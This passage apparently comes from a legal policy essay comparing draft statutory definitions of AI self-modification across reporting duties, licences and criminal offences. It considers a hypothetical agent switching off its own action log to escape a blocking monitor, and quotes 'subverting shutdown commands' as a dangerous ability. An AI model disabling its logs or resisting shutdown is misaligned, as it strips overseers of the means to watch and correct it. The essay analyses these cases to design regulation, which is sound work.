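An action log records what an agent does but doesn't ordinarily determine what it does next, so even the broad draft, read literally, might not cover an agent that switches off its log. If a monitoring program reads the log and blocks dangerous actions, a regulator could argue that the draft does apply, because the log then affects what the agent can do. The agent might also switch the log back on before its task ends, and then the change would not last.

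It seems better to deal with this case separately than to stretch a definition of self-modification to fit it. An amendment submitted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June has separate items for AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or disable it and for AI that autonomously improves. Under that wording, nobody has to decide whether a log is part of the agent's "self" or whether switching it off made the agent better at anything.

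Proving this case also takes planning, because the agent's own log will just stop, which a full disk could also cause. A second copy of the logging settings, kept on a machine the agent cannot write to, would show which account made the change.

### Reports, licences and crimes

The same words can give good results in one kind of law and bad results in another.

| Case and draft | Reporting duty | Licence | Crime |
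|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note, broad draft | Too many reports, unless small notes are exempt | Permission before every note | Ordinary use becomes an offence |
| Nightly adapter, lineage draft | The operator reports the series | One licence could cover the series | Hard to say who committed the offence |
| Approved run on a copy, narrow draft | Nothing to report | Covered, if the agency has not approved it | No offence, if the approver had authority |
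| Data and grades, lineage draft | The developer reports totals | Permission for each frontier successor | Depends on what "material" means |
| Action log, broad draft | The operator reports it if in doubt | A licence condition can require the log | A court would probably find no offence |

A reporting duty can tolerate doubtful cases, because an operator unsure whether its nightly update counts can report it, or ask the agency, as the Court expected businesses like Flipside to do. The lineage draft is the best of the three for a reporting duty, although it needs an extra clause for scaffolding changes like the rewritten loop. The broad draft would need so many exemptions for memory notes that the exemptions would, in effect, determine what counts as self-modification.

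A licence requires permission in advance, so the main drawback of an over-inclusive definition is delay. Licensing also changes the meaning of the narrow draft. If only an agency can authorise a change, a fine-tuning run that the company approved but the agency did not becomes self-modification, even though the engineers did nothing differently.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation that includes a licence-like rule. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. The wait would apply to the data and grades in case 7. He surely doesn't mean it to cover small updates, but a statute that combined his waiting period with the lineage draft could cover them. If every nightly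 adapter counted as a new model, a 60-day wait would allow about six updates a year. To permit nightly updates, the agency would have to license them as a series, with limits on what may change.

A licence could also require each company to name the people who may approve changes. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests financial regulation as a model, because firms there already have to say who is in charge of each automated system they use. But courts may not treat licences leniently. In *Flipside*, the Court noted that the village's licence had a prohibitory and stigmatising effect, which might justify a relatively strict test even though the penalties were only fines.

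Over-inclusion is the most serious fault in a definition of a crime, and the broad draft fails because it would cover the note about metric units. The lineage draft is weak because "material contribution" is vague. In *Connally*, the Court quoted an earlier decision against a law that made it an offence to run too few streetcars to avoid "crowding", since juries could disagree about whether a car was crowded. Juries could also reasonably disagree about whether a thousand synthetic examples in a training set of a billion were material.

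The narrow draft comes closest to a workable offence, but it needs two changes. "Without authorisation" should refer to a written list of people entitled to approve changes, so that an engineer isn't in the position of the rifle instructor. The offence should also require that a person knowingly caused or allowed the change. This would give a defence to an engineer who reasonably believed her manager's approval was enough, and to an operator whose model changed its weights through a fault nobody knew about.

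That offence still wouldn't cover the action log. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying that his ban covers systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". That example is clear, but a defendant could argue for years about whether switching off a log is also a "dangerous ability". Khanna's plan to punish people who disable logging is easier to apply when a person turns off the log. When the agent does it, a prosecutor would need a further offence, such as knowingly giving an agent control of its own log.
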